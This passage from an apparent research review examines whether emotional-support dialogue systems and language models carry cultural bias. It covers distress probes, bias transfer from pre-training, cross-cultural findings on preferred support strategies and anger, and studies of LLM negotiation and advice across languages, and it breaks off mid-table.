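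To estimate how much distress Llama detected in the user, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the numbers inside the model. The probes rated the distress at each point in the conversation as none, mild, or moderate or greater. With the probes, the researchers didn't have to ask Llama about the user's distress, which could have changed its replies.

The share of replies that validated the user's view rose from 28.4% at the lowest level of estimated distress to 59.4% at the highest. The share that taught the user something, such as facts or a skill, fell from 35.8% to 8.3%. Advice was about equally common at every level. A user whose distress the model underestimated would therefore tend to get more teaching and less validation than someone who sounded more upset.

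The fall in teaching is the more reliable result. It also appeared in a second model, OLMo-3-7B, whereas validation in that model stayed between about 60% and 67% whatever the level of distress. Validation is also hard to label. Two human annotators hardly agreed on it (kappa 0.16), and the labelling model applied the label more often than either of them did. For teaching, agreement between the labelling model and each annotator was moderate (kappa 0.48 and 0.53).

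Star and colleagues present these shifts as correlations. A question about custody law may sound less distressed than a message about loneliness and also need a more factual reply, so the topic could explain part of the pattern. To prove that the emotion estimate itself affects the strategy, researchers would have to change the estimate inside the model while keeping the message the same.

The model can also overestimate distress. In posts that people had rated as showing no distress, the probes detected at least mild distress in all but 17.6% of the messages. Some mismatch is natural because the human ratings covered whole posts and the probe readings came from single points in a conversation, but the researchers consider the model's estimate too high overall. A person who calmly wanted instructions might get reassurance instead. In one simulated conversation, a 16-year-old who was about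 to become a father asked where to find parenting courses, and the reply ended by telling him he would be "an amazing dad".

The strategy also varied by forum. After the researchers controlled for estimated distress, replies to posts from r/AskMen, where people ask men questions, had about twice the odds of containing encouragement as replies to posts from the women's forum r/TwoXChromosomes. The researchers attribute such differences more to topics and writing habits than to who the users were. As in EmoDynamiX, the text can affect the strategy independently of the emotion estimate.

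Both models are small compared with the assistants most people use, and the study didn't compare users from different countries. It is evidence that a different estimate of distress goes with a different kind of support. The concern also assumes that models estimate distress less accurately for some cultures, and that part depends on the studies of emotion recognition.

### Whether early bias survives later training

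According to the bias transfer hypothesis, stereotypes from pre-training reappear in the finished application, so training on good support conversations would not override a slant that the encoder had already picked up. Most tests of this hypothesis deal with gender or race rather than conversational norms, so they suggest what could happen in dialogue systems but do not measure it.

The test closest to EmoDynamiX's text encoder gives some support to the hopeful view. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) also fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify texts, both to identify people's occupations from their online biographies and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia. Before fine-tuning, they changed the encoder's bias by removing gender associations, adding random noise or skipping pre-training.

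However much the researchers reduced the encoder's bias, the finished classifier was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a biography that used "he" as from one that used "she". The fine-tuning data predicted the classifier's bias much better than the encoder's bias did. In the occupation task, a 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5% improvement in this ratio, compared with only 0.5% for a large reduction in the encoder's bias.

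Steed and colleagues also found that the encoder's bias and the classifier's bias were correlated before any intervention. They attribute this to the same cultural associations appearing in both sets of training data. In a support system, RoBERTa and ESConv could likewise both reflect a preference for talking openly about feelings, and their biases would then match even if neither caused the other.

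Balancing the number of "he" and "she" biographies for each occupation in the fine-tuning data hardly affected the pre-trained model. By analogy, adding a few hundred conversations with Japanese users to ESConv might not be enough to change how a planner treats them.

These results suggest that, for EmoDynamiX, the strategy labels matter more than what RoBERTa learned in pre-training. They are less reassuring about the emotion recogniser, because its mistakes reach the planner as input. Fine-tuning could teach the planner to treat a "neutral" label as unreliable only if the training conversations included enough people who hid their feelings and supporters who noticed.

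Earlier work had already cast doubt on a simple link between bias inside a model and bias in its use. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) studied word embeddings, an older way of representing each word as one fixed vector. They made the vectors more or less biased, then used them to detect hate speech in English and Spanish and to work out whom English pronouns refer to. The bias in the vectors did not reliably predict the bias in these applications. The vectors stayed fixed while the rest of the system learned, so later training can't have erased their bias.

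Part of the mismatch came from how bias was measured. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison using the same words to measure both kinds of bias. It found a moderate to high correlation for pronouns, but still little or none for hate speech. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) also found that associations inside a model are poor predictors of biased decisions. As described earlier, Japanese and English emotion words are unusually close in a multilingual encoder. That is a reason to test a Japanese support system, but not evidence that it chooses the wrong strategies.

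Other studies have found that bias does carry over. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) added an extra round of training to reduce bias before fine-tuning a model for its final task, and the reduction lasted. Steed and colleagues see no conflict with their own results, since the extra round is a form of fine-tuning.

The clearest case involves nationality. *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) tested how models summarise short biographies after the names in them are replaced. One summary of a French runner's biography, with his name changed to Naoki Tsukahara, said he was born in Tokyo, which contradicted the text. The model BART made such errors in 27% of summaries with Asian names and 3% of those with American names. Across nationalities, the error rate was highly correlated (0.80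 to 0.94) with how strongly the pre-trained model linked a name to a country.

Ladhak and colleagues nearly halved the overall error rate, from 12.9% to 6.7%, by training only a small set of added parameters when they fine-tuned the model. But Asian names still had by far the most errors. A support system could improve in the same way, making fewer poor choices for everyone but still the most for the same groups, and an average score would show only the improvement.

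The results for prompted language models are similar. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) compared each model's preferences when it simply continued a sentence with its answers to a multiple-choice prompt, using the same measure of bias for both. For gender and occupation, the correlation was at least 0.94 in all four models, and for nationality, in a separate question-answering test, it was at least 0.42. This is partly to be expected, because prompting doesn't change the model's weights. The correlation also reflects only the pattern of bias, not its amount. In Llama 3 70B, gender bias fell by about half with prompting.

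Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) provide a better test of cause in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned each of two pre-trained models on both models' instruction data, then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to prefer a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". Models that shared their pre-training had more similar biases than models that shared their fine-tuning data. The two main models, OLMo and T5, also differ in architecture, so pre-training data may not fully explain the result. A bias in reasoning about percentages may also work quite differently from a habit of offering advice.

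These results may differ because the models were built for different tasks. Steed and colleagues trained a classifier on many thousands of labelled examples for one narrow task, which gives the new data a lot of influence. The studies that found strong transfer mostly used models that write text or answer many kinds of questions, and these models can keep more of their original behaviour. If this explanation is right, a general-purpose chatbot is more likely than EmoDynamiX's planner to retain norms from pre-training.

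Sentiment analysis, which sorts texts into positive and negative, is the closest of these applications to emotion recognition. *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez, 2023) tests what happens when a developer lacks labelled data in a language and uses English labels instead. It compares three kinds of model. The first was pre-trained only on the target language, then trained on labelled product reviews in that language. The other two were pre-trained on many languages, then trained on labelled reviews, one in the target language and the other in English. The paper measures bias by changing only how a sentence describes a person, for instance from "that person" to "that Korean person", and checking whether the sentiment score changes.

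The models that relied on English reviews were usually more biased than the single-language models, and never clearly less biased, even though they had trained on about ten times as many reviews. Most of the increase came from multilingual pre-training, not from the English labels. In Japanese, for example, multilingual pre-training turned a model with almost no gender bias into one biased against men. But English labels were the main cause of the change in gender bias in Chinese and of the increase in bias against immigrants in Spanish.

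This matters to anyone adapting EmoDynamiX to Japanese with a multilingual encoder and the existing English emotion labels, because the new encoder could bring its own biases, and Japanese labels alone might not remove them. The researchers caution that the change may be a side effect of multilingual training rather than imported foreign stereotypes. Their test covers only the people a sentence mentions, so a recogniser could treat "that Korean person" fairly and still misread messages that Koreans write.

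*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on the values of one group, such as secular Chinese people, by training a small add-on to the model. The add-on shifted the answers for every other group in the same direction, with larger side effects for groups further from the target culture. Fine-tuning can change a model's cultural leanings, but it may also change them for people who didn't need the change.

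*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) trained models towards one end of a cultural dimension, then instructed them to answer from the other end. It describes the models collapsing towards the trained default and losing the ability to adopt other perspectives on request. If this also applies to emotional support, a model trained on one idea of good support might keep to it even when a user asks for something else.

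For most models, the later stages of training may contain little data to counteract norms learned early. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) found that explicitly cultural content is most common in pre-training data and becomes rarer in later stages, which increasingly concentrate on mathematics, code and science. But models can learn about a culture from more than explicit content, such as an article about a festival. A chat in which someone says "it's fine" and a friend responds with cheerful advice also teaches a norm, though it would probably not count as cultural content.

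## Which strategies people in different cultures find helpful

Giving advice where an American counsellor would have offered comfort is a fault in a system only if the advice helps the user less than comfort would. Judging this requires knowing what people in different cultures find helpful. Psychologists have studied this among friends, relatives, couples and negotiators, but seldom among people who confide in software, so their results are a rough guide.

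Most of this research separates emotion-focused support, which comforts, from problem-focused support, which gives advice, information or practical help. This is close to the division between ESConv's emotional and task-oriented strategies.

### Support without talking about the problem

Kim, Sherman and Taylor (2008), in *Culture and Social Support*, reviewed studies, many of them their own, in which Asians and Asian Americans reported seeking less support under stress than European Americans did. To explain the difference, they considered whether Asian Americans receive help without asking, believe that people should solve their own problems, or fear that asking would harm their relationships, for example by worrying a friend or causing them to lose face. Asian American participants agreed with all three explanations more than European Americans did, but only the fear of harming relationships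 accounted for the difference.

An experiment with couples supports this explanation. One partner had to prepare a speech while the other worked on a puzzle, and a hidden camera recorded them. Asian Americans asked for more help when their partner had an easy puzzle than when the partner had a hard one. European Americans asked equally often in both cases.

Kim and colleagues also distinguish explicit support, in which a person brings up a problem and gets advice or comfort, from implicit support, the comfort of having other people around or thinking of them without discussing the problem. In a laboratory test of the two, students had to give a speech and do mental arithmetic. Beforehand, some wrote a letter asking people close to them for advice and support, some wrote about a group they belonged to and why it mattered to them, and a control group wrote about something neutral. Asian Americans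 who wrote the letter had higher levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, than those who did either of the other writing tasks. For European Americans, the letter worked better than writing about a group, which left them more stressed than the neutral task did.

In a week-long diary study of Korean and European American students, Koreans were more satisfied with their day the more people they had been in touch with, whether or not they had mentioned what was bothering them. Talking about the problem therefore went with a better day, but also with more regret and shame. Among European Americans, only talking about the problem was related to satisfaction, and it did not go with more regret or shame.

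These findings pose a problem for emotional support systems, because ESConv has no label for implicit support. The nearest label is "Others", and a planner trained on ESConv will usually start by asking what is wrong. But if Asian Americans hold back to avoid burdening their partners, as the puzzle experiment suggests, some may tell a chatbot what they wouldn't tell a friend, because a chatbot can't be burdened. Others may hold back out of habit, even with a chatbot.

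Later work has confirmed the basic difference. In *Cultural differences in social support seeking* (2022), Japanese participants sought support less often than European Canadians, partly because they reported less empathic concern (sympathy for people in need). In a second study, Japanese participants were also lonelier than European Americans. Seeking less support is therefore poor evidence of needing less. Kim and colleagues warn that an American teacher or manager may mistake a person's silence for contentment, and a recogniser that labels "It's fine" as neutral makes a similar mistake.

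### What people give and what they like to receive

Japanese people seem to comfort each other less often than Americans do. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *Culture and social support provision*, asked people about their social interactions over the previous 24 hours. European Americans reported giving emotion-focused support more often than problem-focused support, and the Japanese reported the opposite. When asked about a major stressor faced by someone close to them, though, the Japanese reported giving both kinds equally.

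It would be easy to conclude that a system should give Japanese users more advice. Morling, Uchida and Frentrup (2015), in *Social Support in Two Cultures*, found good reason not to. They had about 50 students in each country describe recent occasions when someone had done something for them, and research assistants sorted the descriptions:

| Kind of support | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
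| Emotional, requested | 25 | 6 |
| Emotional, not requested | 67 | 20 |
| Problem-based, requested | 83 | 87 |
| Problem-based, not requested | 53 | 100 |

Emotional support made up 40% of the American examples and 12% of the Japanese ones. But the Japanese students felt better about the emotional support they received than about the practical help, while Americans rated the two about equally. Another 230 students then read translated examples from both countries without knowing where they came from. Japanese readers again expected to feel less stressed and more competent after emotional support. Morling and colleagues suggest that practical help in Japan can seem officious, especially when the recipient doesn't need it.

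Need generally mattered more in the Japanese examples. For problem-based support, each extra point of need on a five-point scale was associated with an outcome 0.30 points better in Japan and 0.10 points better in the United States, on a scale from −3 to +3. One Japanese student described hiding a low mood until a friend noticed and casually asked, "Are you alright?" The question also showed that the friend had seen something was wrong, and a system can't do this if its recogniser has missed the feeling.

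The researchers expected Americans to prefer support they had asked for and Japanese students to prefer support they had not asked for, but found roughly the reverse. The comparison has limits for dialogue systems, because many examples of practical support were things software can't provide, such as lifts home, class notes and help untangling bicycles, and only six Japanese examples involved a request for emotional support.

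Training data made up of human replies, such as the CultureCare dataset, records what people from a culture say to someone in distress, which can differ from the support people in that culture like to receive. A planner trained to imitate Japanese supporters might learn to give the practical help that Japanese recipients like less.

The same kind of emotional support can have different effects in different cultures. In a study where 85 people in the United States and 78 in Singapore reconstructed their day episode by episode, support that built up their self-esteem was followed by less stress among the Americans and more among the Singaporeans. ESConv's "affirmation and reassurance" strategy often involves this kind of support.

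### Advice and directive counselling

Researchers have studied Chinese and American judgements of comforting more than most. In *Explaining Cultural Differences in Evaluations of Emotional Support Behaviors*, Burleson and Mortenson (2003) asked whether cultures prefer different approaches and whether people's values or their goals in the conversation could explain the differences. In related research on how people manage their feelings, both Chinese and European American respondents held that people should voice distress and face what troubles them. The Chinese respondents also favoured dealing with the practical problem and toning down emotional displays to preserve harmony, whereas the Americans put more weight on expressing feelings.

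The two groups also largely agree about when to give advice. In an experiment on the order of supportive moves, both Americans and Chinese rated advice more highly, and were more willing to follow it, when it came after comfort and questions about the problem. This order is close to the explore, comfort and act sequence that ESConv's supporters learned. Americans rated advice given in this order more highly than Chinese participants did. The advice in the experiment was gently worded, so we can't infer from it how either group would respond to blunt instructions.

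Preferences seem to differ more over unsolicited advice. Tavakoli (2013) describes an earlier comparison in which Iranians requested more advice than Canadians did, and Canadians felt more pressured by unsolicited advice. Yulia Chentsova Dutton and Erina MacGeorge planned to compare advice among European Americans, Chinese, Russians and African Americans, according to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants. They expected people to welcome advice more in communities that value solving practical problems together, such as Russian and African American ones. This was a hypothesis for the project to test, so it isn't evidence about Russian users.

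According to a linguistic comparison of Russian and English, the word "advice" carries Anglo assumptions about how far one person may direct another, and its closest Russian counterparts reflect different norms. If so, the label "providing suggestions" is not neutral either. Under ESConv's definition, supporters should not overstep, but a Russian friend who says plainly what to do might not consider that overstepping.

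These findings don't establish that clients from some cultures want a directive counsellor, one who tells them what to do. Tavakoli raises the possibility and asks whether counsellors should tailor their advice to a client's background, but a preference for advice from relatives may not carry over to a professional, or to a chatbot with no experience of life. Kim and colleagues note that surprisingly few researchers have measured how well psychological treatment works for Asians and Asian Americans. They suspect that heavy emphasis on disclosure limits the benefit, but they also mention other reasons why people avoid treatment, including distrust of mainstream American society and not knowing which services exist. This evidence doesn't justify building a system that skips straight to instructions for Asian users.

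### Anger in dignity, face and honour cultures

The most helpful response to conflict may also depend on culture. Cultural psychologists often distinguish three types of culture by where a person's worth comes from. In a dignity culture, everyone has worth that others can't take away, so an insult hurts but doesn't lower the victim's standing. In a face culture, worth depends on the regard of others within a hierarchy, and people avoid open confrontation to protect their own standing and other people's. In an honour culture, people have to claim and defend their worth, and someone who lets an insult pass invites more insults.

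Researchers usually treat the northern United States and northern Europe as dignity cultures, East Asia as a face culture, and parts of the Middle East, the Mediterranean, Latin America and the American South as honour cultures. These groupings, like Hall's lists of high-context countries, are useful for forming hypotheses but bad for sorting individual users.

The user whose manager gave away her project could get quite different advice in each type of culture. In a dignity culture, she could raise the matter with him directly. In a face culture, speaking to a trusted intermediary might protect them both. In an honour culture, saying nothing could lose her the respect of her colleagues. The theory is also relevant to systems that handle disputes, which are the subject of the KODIS dialogue corpus.

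Anger is the best-studied case. Three experiments with 467 students at a university in the western United States compared European Americans with students of East Asian background. In the second experiment, 155 students sold mobile phones to a computer program that they believed was another student. Some received only the buyer's offers, while others also received messages such as "This offer makes me really angry." European Americans conceded more to the angry buyer than to the one that sent only offers, while the East Asian group conceded less. The interaction between anger and culture accounted for about 8% of the variance left after other effects (a partial eta squared of 0.08).

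Both groups recognised the anger equally well but responded to it differently, so a dialogue system with a perfect emotion recogniser could still misjudge the effect of an angry message.

The third experiment tested whether norms caused the difference. When students read that expressing anger in negotiations was common and acceptable, the East Asian group conceded as much as European Americans normally did. When they read that it was unacceptable, European Americans conceded as little as the East Asian group normally did. Since a sentence of instructions could remove the difference, it depends on what people consider appropriate in a situation and can't be a fixed trait.

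The broader evidence is less clear. *The advantages and disadvantages of interpersonal anger* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) combined 185 results from 67 papers with 15,462 participants. The table gives the averages as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, with the number of results in brackets.

| Effect of anger | Western samples | Eastern samples |
|---|---|---|
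| Concessions, compared with a neutral person | 0.33 (22) | −0.13 (4) |
| Concessions, compared with a happy person | 0.50 (20) | 0.35 (3) |
| Attitude to the angry person, compared with a neutral one | −1.01 (27) | −0.55 (7) |
| Attitude to the angry person, compared with a happy one | −1.43 (23) | −1.04 (6) |

Angry people won more concessions than neutral people in Western samples but not in Eastern ones, and the difference was statistically significant. Because there were only four Eastern results, the true effect in Eastern samples could plausibly be anywhere from −0.55 to 0.30. The meta-analysis therefore supports the claim that anger works less well on East Asians, but it doesn't establish that anger backfires. When angry people were compared with happy people, the cultural difference was not significant.

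Compared with staying neutral, expressing anger damaged attitudes toward a person more in Western samples. This result is harder to reconcile with the theory, because if anger offends more in face cultures, people there should think worse of the angry person. East Asian participants may have been more reluctant to give harsh ratings, or Westerners may give in to people they have come to dislike.

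Power seems to matter more than culture. Compared with a neutral person, an angry one had a large effect on recipients with little power (0.88) and none on those with more (−0.03), although each figure rests on three results. Bertram and Sharma (2024), in *Does it pay to be angry in intercultural negotiations*, call the findings on anger contradictory and propose that the counterpart's power and personality determine the outcome. For the user with the lost project, the man's position as her manager probably matters more than the country they live in.

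Winning a concession from a computer program is also a narrow measure of success. *Tactical anger in negotiation* (Jang and Bottom, 2022) reports that when two people negotiated freely, expressed anger generally reduced trust and made the parties worse at carrying out the deal. A support system that encouraged an American user to show more anger because it wins concessions would ignore these harms.

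### How far these findings apply

Many participants were students at selective universities. Morling and colleagues compared participants in Delaware and Kyoto, and all three anger experiments took place at one American university. Students are young, and few have had to deal with in-laws, a mortgage or a difficult manager. Their problems differ from those of the people most likely to need support.

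Two online studies of 1,012 adults, with an average age of about 40, compared how European Americans and Japanese people support a close friend. In the first, participants imagined that their closest friend had a problem, and European Americans were more likely than the Japanese to offer emotional support (4.20 against 3.07 on a scale from 0 to 6). In the second, participants reported what they had done for a friend, and the gap was about half as large (3.49 against 2.97). The Japanese scored higher on attentiveness, which means keeping an eye on a friend without raising the problem. However, European Americans gave more practical support and spent more time with the friend without discussing the problem, although in theory such company is a typically East Asian form of support.

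The two groups' scores also overlap a lot. If scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen European American would report more emotional support than a randomly chosen Japanese participant about 75% of the time in the first study and 60% in the second. As with the tightness scores, nationality is therefore a poor guide to an individual user.

Nearly all the comparisons involve two groups, usually European Americans and people from Japan, Korea or China. The two countries differ in wealth, religion, housing and health care as well as in individualism, so researchers can't tell which difference explains the results. The comparisons also provide little evidence about the rest of the world. Kim and colleagues expected Latin American and Middle Eastern patterns to differ from both, and this research doesn't support designing a system that treats every non-Western user like a Japanese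 student.

Migration also complicates these comparisons. In the anger experiments, most members of the "East Asian" group came from countries as different as China, Vietnam and Indonesia, but all were studying in the United States. People who choose to study abroad may differ from those who stay, and they adapt. Kim and colleagues found that Asian immigrants differed more from European Americans than later generations of Asian Americans did. This is good evidence that exposure to a culture matters, and it means that "Asian" in an American sample covers people with quite different preferences. In *Chinese Evaluations of Emotional Support Skills, Goals, and Behaviors*, Burleson, Liu and colleagues (2006) used a better design, comparing Chinese people in China with both Americans and Chinese people living abroad.

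The findings are also getting old. Kim and colleagues collected their student diaries before 2008, and attitudes to therapy and to discussing feelings online may have changed since. More recent studies point in the same direction, but they used different questions and participants, so they can't show whether the gap has narrowed.

### When two errors cancel out

Even if some restrained users do prefer advice, a system that gave them advice because it mistook their restraint for calm would match their preference only by luck.

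Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner offers consolation to users whose sadness is detected and advice to everyone else. Of 100 users who are sad but restrained, its recogniser detects sadness in 40. Suppose also that 70 of the 100 prefer advice and 30 prefer consolation, and that these preferences are unrelated to whether their sadness is detected. Then 42 of the 60 users who get advice wanted it, as did 12 of the 40 who get consolation, so the system suits 54 users. If its developers replace the recogniser with a perfect one, all 100 get consolation, which suits only 30.

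| Users who prefer advice | Suited when the recogniser detects 40 | Suited when it detects all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 54 | 30 |
| 30 of 100 | 46 | 70 |

In the first row, the better recogniser makes the system worse because it exposes a rule in the planner ("console sad people") that doesn't fit these users. In the second row, the better recogniser helps. In the first case, a developer who measured only user satisfaction would keep the faulty recogniser. Measuring only recognition accuracy would lead the developer to replace it and report progress, even though more users left dissatisfied.

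A system that misses someone's sadness may still happen to offer the advice they want, but it can't respond if the sadness deepens, and it may misjudge the next turn, when the person no longer wants advice. Such lucky matches may also be rarer than stereotypes imply, since the Japanese students in Morling and colleagues' study liked emotional support better than practical help. Researchers therefore need to measure recognition error against what the user felt and, separately, unsuitable behaviour against what the user found helpful.

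## Measured differences in what dialogue systems do

Most studies record what a system does for people from different countries or in different languages, but few also ask those people whether it helped. A model may give blunter advice in English than in Korean and still suit both groups of readers. To show that it serves Korean users worse, researchers need a standard that comes from Korean users, such as their ratings. To show that an English-trained component is responsible, they have to replace that component and keep everything else the same.

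### Habits that models have with everyone

Any cultural comparison has to allow for the habits a model has with all its users. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024) devised a score for strategy preference bias in *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?*. It draws on the cases where a model and ESConv's human supporter chose different strategies. Let w_ij be the number of times the model chose strategy i where the supporter had chosen strategy j. Every strategy starts with a preference p of 1, and a formula then updates the preferences again and again until they settle:

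p_i ← [Σ_j w_ij p_j / (p_i + p_j)] / [Σ_j w_ji / (p_i + p_j)]

A strategy ends up with a high preference if the model often uses it in place of others and seldom does the reverse. After rescaling the preferences so that they average 1, Kang and colleagues take their standard deviation as the bias score, where n is the number of strategies:

B = √(Σ_i (p_i − 1)² / n)

Suppose there were only two strategies, and a model gives suggestions 75 times where the supporter asked a question and asks a question 25 times where the supporter gave a suggestion. The model's preference for suggestions is then three times its preference for questions, so the two values are 1.5 and 0.5, and B is 0.5. A model with balanced errors would score 0. With ESConv's eight strategies, the highest possible score is about 2.6.

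Wan and colleagues report a score of 0.45 on ESConv for EmoDynamiX, a dedicated planner, against 0.73 to 1.29 for prompted language models. A score of 0 means that a system uses each strategy exactly as often as ESConv's supporters did, so EmoDynamiX came closer to their mix of strategies. It could still be culturally biased, because if those supporters had culturally specific habits, a planner that copied them perfectly would score 0.

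In a study of peer tutoring that Wan and colleagues cite, models such as ChatGPT often used direct wording where more tentative wording would have helped repair a poor relationship. People who expect tact would presumably mind this most.

*HEART* (2026), a benchmark of 300 support dialogues from ESConv, compares language models directly with people. For each dialogue, three people and 16 models wrote the supporter's next message, and the researchers sorted the messages into 15 strategies. The gap between the most and least used strategy was 60 percentage points for people and 71 to 80 points for the four main families of models. The models relied heavily on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement. In 20 dialogues where the help-seeker was angry or resisted help, people more often named the tension or set a limit, while the models tended to keep reassuring and solving problems.

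Raters didn't seem to mind the models' habits. They preferred the model's message in 46.8% of comparisons and the person's in 35.8%, with the rest tied. But they were reading someone else's conversation and judging one message at a time, so they had no chance to tire of hearing the same reassurance repeatedly. The human messages also came from a pool of 12 people, whose personal habits may partly cancel out. The dialogues are in English and, as *HEART* acknowledges, assume Western norms of support, so the comparison can't show how people elsewhere would react to the models' habits.

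The direction of the bias also varies between systems. EmoDynamiX often made suggestions where ESConv's supporters had offered comfort, while the models in *HEART* leaned towards comfort. A Japanese user who got too much advice from one product might get too much reassurance from another, and an American using the same two products would have the same experience.

### A satisfaction model trained on American disputes

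*KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) tested a pair of models, arranged like EmoDynamiX's recogniser and planner, on people from several countries. Its 4,061 participants, from more than 75 countries, acted out a dispute by text chat. In the scenario, a buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller insists that the order was correct and that all sales are final. Each has also learned that the other posted a hostile review.

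GPT-4o rated every message for the intensity of anger, compassion, sadness, joy, fear and surprise. A linear regression then used these ratings, but not the words of the messages, to predict how participants felt afterwards about the outcome, the process, themselves and the other person. Hale and colleagues trained the regression on half of the chats between two Americans and tested it on the other half and on chats from four other countries. They repeated the training and testing 1,000 times with different halves.

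| Country | Pairs from that country | Variance in satisfaction explained | The same for mixed-nation pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 826 | 23.6% | 22.7% |
| Canada | 135 | 21.1% | 21.4% |
| United Kingdom | 148 | 18.8% | 21.5% |
| Mexico | 96 | 13.7% | 17.0% |
| South Africa | 84 | 4.7% | 15.7% |

The American regression worked nearly as well for Canadians, less well for Mexicans and hardly at all for South Africans. This order roughly matches each country's cultural similarity to the United States. When the researchers grouped countries by participants' answers to a questionnaire on dignity, face and honour, Britain and Canada fell into the same group as the United States, and Mexico and South Africa fell into two other groups. The figures for mixed pairs vary less, probably because one person in each pair came from another country.

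Hale and colleagues can't tell what caused the drop. GPT-4o may have misread the emotions, for instance by overestimating the anger in South African messages. Or it may have identified them correctly, but anger and compassion may relate differently to satisfaction in South Africa. They think both probably contribute. To separate the two, they would need emotion labels from people in each country, which they didn't have.

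A third possibility is that expressed emotion was a poor guide to satisfaction among these South African participants, whatever the regression's training data. A regression trained on South African chats would help settle this, but Hale and colleagues don't report one, and 84 pairs would be a small training set.

Unlike most others, though, the study uses a standard set by the participants themselves. It shows that a component trained on Americans predicts satisfaction less accurately for some non-Americans. It doesn't show that a system would treat them worse, because the regression isn't used to select responses. A mediation tool that used the regression to decide when to step in would probably have the worst timing in South African disputes, but this is a guess.

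### The same negotiation in another language

A simpler approach is to give a model the same task in two languages. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, Eom and Khandwekar (2026) had two copies of Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash haggle over 12 items from the classified-ads site Craigslist. Each side had a private target price. The buyer was told to be cooperative, told to be headstrong, or given neither instruction, and the seller sometimes needed cash quickly. They ran every combination three times in English and three times in Korean, for a total of 432 negotiations.

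The two sides reached agreement in 52.5% of the English negotiations and 77.3% of the Korean ones. The gap depended on the buyer's instructions:

| Buyer | Agreement in English | Agreement in Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| No special instructions | 25.0% | 73.6% |
| Headstrong | 34.0% | 59.7% |

Buyers opened with almost the same offers in both languages, but Korean-speaking sellers later lowered their price further than English-speaking sellers did. The extra concession was about a third of the distance between the buyer's and seller's private targets. Agreed prices were also closer to the buyer's target in Korean, although this compares different sets of deals, since many negotiations that succeeded in Korean had failed in English.

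Most English failures happened because one side walked away. When the buyer had no special instructions and the seller was in no hurry, only 11.1% of English negotiations succeeded. The buyer typically treated its target price as an absolute limit and left within eight turns. Eom and Khandwekar caution that this low success rate widens the overall gap and may be specific to their prompt and model.

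Politeness is one possible explanation. According to a second model's labels, Korean-speaking sellers softened 11.7% of the moves that could cause offence, such as refusals and counter-offers, compared with 3.6% for English-speaking sellers. Softer refusals may have kept the buyer talking, but the researchers did not test this. They also only spot-checked the labels.

They then repeated the experiment with Qwen3.7 Flash, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as both buyer and seller. Agreement was again higher in Korean (48.6%, against 34.7% in English), and sellers again conceded more, so the direction of the effect is probably not specific to Gemini. Its size is very uncertain, because the 13.9-point difference has a confidence interval of 0.0 to 28.7. Unlike with Gemini, even cooperative buyers agreed more often in Korean.

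Eom and Khandwekar translated the instructions as well as the conversation. If the Korean wording of "headstrong" is milder than the English, the buyers were following slightly different instructions in each language. That can't be the whole explanation, because agreement still rose from 11.1% in English to 50.0% in Korean when the buyer had no special instructions and the seller had no urgency, which left no persona text to translate. The basic role descriptions and the adverts were also translated, so their wording may have affected the result.

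The experiment shows only that behaviour differed between languages. The adverts kept their American locations and dollar prices, both sides were models, and no Korean negotiators took part, so there is no standard for judging which language produced more suitable bargaining. More agreement also isn't better for everyone, since a person using the Korean-speaking model to sell a bicycle would probably find a buyer more easily but get less money.

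*The Language of Bargaining* (2026) found the opposite effect on agreement. Sinha, Kumar and colleagues ran 4,320 games between older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in English, Hindi, Gujarati and Punjabi. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Models accepted 93.1% of the time in English, 86.7% in Punjabi and 84.4% in Gujarati. The Hindi figure, 88.3%, wasn't significantly different from the English one. Models playing in Punjabi made lower opening offers (38 out of 100 on average, compared with 43 in English), which might explain some of the refusals. Models playing in Gujarati offered as much as those playing in English but were still refused more often.

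The effect also depended on the game. When the models bought and sold goods, the task closest to the Craigslist experiment, they agreed at least 97% of the time in every language. When they traded resources to reach individual goals, they exchanged more in all three Indian languages than in English, with no significant difference in which player did better.

Sinha and colleagues largely avoided the problem of translated prompts by keeping the instructions in English and adding a sentence that told each player to speak and bargain only in a given language, such as Punjabi. Results were similar when they wrote that sentence in the target language. But the English games had no equivalent sentence. Telling a model to bargain in Punjabi and "negotiate accordingly" may lead it to play a character, so language alone may not explain the whole difference from the English games.

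The models in both studies bargained differently in different languages, which doesn't fit well with the worry that models apply American norms to everyone. They may have learned something about how Korean or Gujarati speakers bargain, or they may have been less competent in those languages, or both. Telling adaptation from error would require a comparison with human negotiators.

### Advice, validation and comfort

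Advice on personal problems also changes with the language. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), Won and Hu gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, 600 questions from an English-language forum about getting on with other people. They compared two ways of getting advice for speakers of 12 other languages. The model either received a translated question and answered in that language, or received the English question and answered in English as if it were a native speaker of that language.

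The model had to write advice and choose between confronting the other person, disengaging and redirecting. For the user whose manager gave her project away, confronting would mean raising it with him, disengaging would mean letting it drop, and redirecting might mean asking someone to mediate.

| How the model answered | Confront | Disengage | Redirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| In English | 34.1% | 13.9% | 52.0% |
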